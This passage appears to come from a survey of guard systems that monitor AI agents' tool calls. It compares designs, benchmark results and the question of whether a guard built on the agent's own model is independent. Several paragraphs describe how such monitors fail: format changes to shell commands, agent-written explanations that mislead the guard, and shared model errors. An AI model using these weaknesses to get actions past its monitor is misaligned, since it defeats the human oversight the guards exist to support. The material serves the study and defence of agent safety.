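GuardAgent takes about as long as the agent it watches. Each round of correcting a faulty program adds 15 to 18 seconds, though corrections are rarely needed. GuardAgent also writes a new program for every request, so nobody can review the program before it runs. LabGuard avoids this problem by using its language model only to translate the rules beforehand.

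Zhaorun Chen, Mintong Kang and Bo Li introduced ShieldAgent in 2025. According to Naik and colleagues, it turns policy documents into circuits of rules that can be verified. ProbGuard's developers say that ShieldAgent uses Markov logic networks to estimate how relevant each rule is to the situation. These networks combine logical rules with probabilities.

### Guards compared on the same tests

Each of these designs has its own tests and baselines, so their scores are weak evidence of which is best. Researchers began to compare competing guards on shared tests in 2026, but most of the guards they tested consist of a single model.

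In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on pairs of cases that had the same history but differed in whether the agent's next action was safe. These pairs keep the guard from treating a particular tool or situation as a sign of danger. On two tests of single tool calls, StepGuard averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. When it guarded a working agent, successful attacks fell by 77% and the share of completed tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points.

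*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested eleven guards on calls from *ToolSafe*'s collection. The AgentDojo calls involve planted instructions, as in Ray's test, while in the AgentHarm calls the user's own request is malicious. The table shows six guards that judge single calls. The last column gives the percentage-point rise in false blocks when the same AgentDojo calls were written as shell commands, the text commands that many coding agents use.

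| Guard | AgentDojo: unsafe calls caught | AgentDojo: safe calls blocked | AgentHarm: unsafe calls caught | AgentHarm: safe calls blocked | Change with shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 1% | 83% | 17% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 8% | 89% | 28% | +2.5 |
| StepGuard | 99% | 4% | 83% | 32% | +0.3 |
| TS-Guard | 88% | 8% | 98% | 48% | +21.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 35% | 95% | 46% | −0.8 |
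| Llama 4 Maverick | 90% | 28% | 73% | 26% | +1.5 |

The best guards handle planted instructions well but do worse on malicious requests, where even Gemini blocks one in six safe calls and misses about one in six unsafe ones.

Changing the format of calls without changing their effect raised the share of safe calls that TS-Guard blocked from 8% to 29%. For three other specialised guards, the share rose by 27 to 47 percentage points. (One of them is also called ShieldAgent but is unrelated to Chen, Kang and Li's design.) A developer therefore has to test a guard on calls in the format that the agent uses. A short program that converted the commands back to the original format removed the problem in these test cases.

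This fits a finding that Demirkiran and Ernstberger cite from *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A guard's accuracy on tool calls depended more on how well it handled structured data than on how well it resisted jailbreaks.

Guards for robots differ widely in how much they slow the agent. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), RoboSafe made the agent take about 20 times as long on safe tasks, and RoboGuard made it take 15 times as long. Llama Guard caused little or no delay. It raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked at the perception stage and on 18.4% when it checked at the planning stage. With the perception check, the agent completed 59.2% of the safe tasks, compared with 61.9% without a guard.

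Naik and colleagues' test comes closest to ordinary office work, with 580 scenarios such as arranging a meeting or looking up orders. Their guard checks whether the details of a tool call are valid, whether the agent has skipped a necessary call, and whether the call is needed at all. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guard turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and two of 429 successes into failures. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt improved its score by only 0.4 percentage points.

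Most of these failures concern correctness rather than safety. A safety bag would not stop a calendar agent from booking a meeting without first checking for conflicts, because the result is only a nuisance. The measured false-block rate of 0.5% is also uncertain. An AI judge graded the runs, and its grades differed from people's on four of 60 sampled cases, so its errors could easily account for a difference of two runs in 429.

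### Gartner's guardian agents and Fox's

The research and advisory company Gartner has popularised "guardian agent" as a commercial term. It distinguishes reviewers, which check the content that an AI system produces; monitors, which track what agents do so that people or other software can follow up; and protectors, which block or adjust actions during operation. In June 2025 Gartner forecast that guardian agents would account for 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030, but a sales forecast is not evidence that the products work.

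Gartner's categories describe what a product does, while Fox's term also describes how the monitor reaches its decisions. Only one of Gartner's three kinds, the protector, can prevent a harmful action by itself. A fixed spending cap that blocks large transfers could count as a protector, even though it doesn't reason about hazards. Fox's Guardian had to build arguments about safety and exchange them with the agent it watched.

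Some recent guards resemble Fox's more closely than Gartner's categories suggest. Naik and colleagues' guard tells the agent what is wrong and lets it revise its plan, much as the Guardian's objection to aspirin led the treating agent to add a second drug. The guard also detects some omissions, an ability Fox and Thomson considered essential in medicine. However, the agent can correct its call but has no way to dispute the objection. AgentSpec's written rules are closer to a safety bag.

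### Whether a similar model makes an independent guard

A guard that uses the same language model as the agent is easy to set up. Xiang and colleagues expect that GuardAgent will usually share its model with the agent it protects, because both jobs require a strong model. But a weakness in that model could make the agent choose a harmful action and the guard approve it. In the common-cause arithmetic, such a weakness raises the share of the agent's failures that the guard misses for the same reason.

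Using a different model for the guard helps only partly, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar mistakes, and so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The study mostly used test questions, not safety decisions, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often a guard would miss its agent's errors.

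Tests of guards also don't show whether a guard shares its agent's misunderstandings. GuardAgent protected a hospital agent and a web agent that both ran on GPT-4. When GuardAgent also used GPT-4, it made correct decisions in 98.7% of the hospital cases and 90.0% of the web cases. With Llama 3.3, the figures were 99.1% and 93.0%. The difference is small, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks that the agents performed correctly, which can't reveal shared misunderstandings.

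Naik and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guard. It raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5, from the same company, by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These results show no obvious disadvantage to guarding an agent with a related model. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and judged the results, so the test could have missed an error that all the Claude models share.

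The agent can influence a guard even if their models are unrelated. Many guards read the agent's explanation for making a call, and any text that a guard reads can mislead it. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed these explanations from the AgentDojo calls, Claude Sonnet 5 blocked fewer safe calls and caught as many unsafe ones, but three other guards blocked 4 to 12 percentage points more of the safe calls. Withholding the explanation therefore makes a guard more independent but can make it less accurate.

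A better test would collect harmful calls that a particular agent made by mistake and measure how many each guard misses. If a guard built on the agent's own model missed more of these than a guard that was equally accurate on other calls, the difference would show how much independence was lost by sharing the model. For hazards that a developer can state exactly, a fixed rule such as a spending cap avoids this problem because it does not depend on a language model's judgment.
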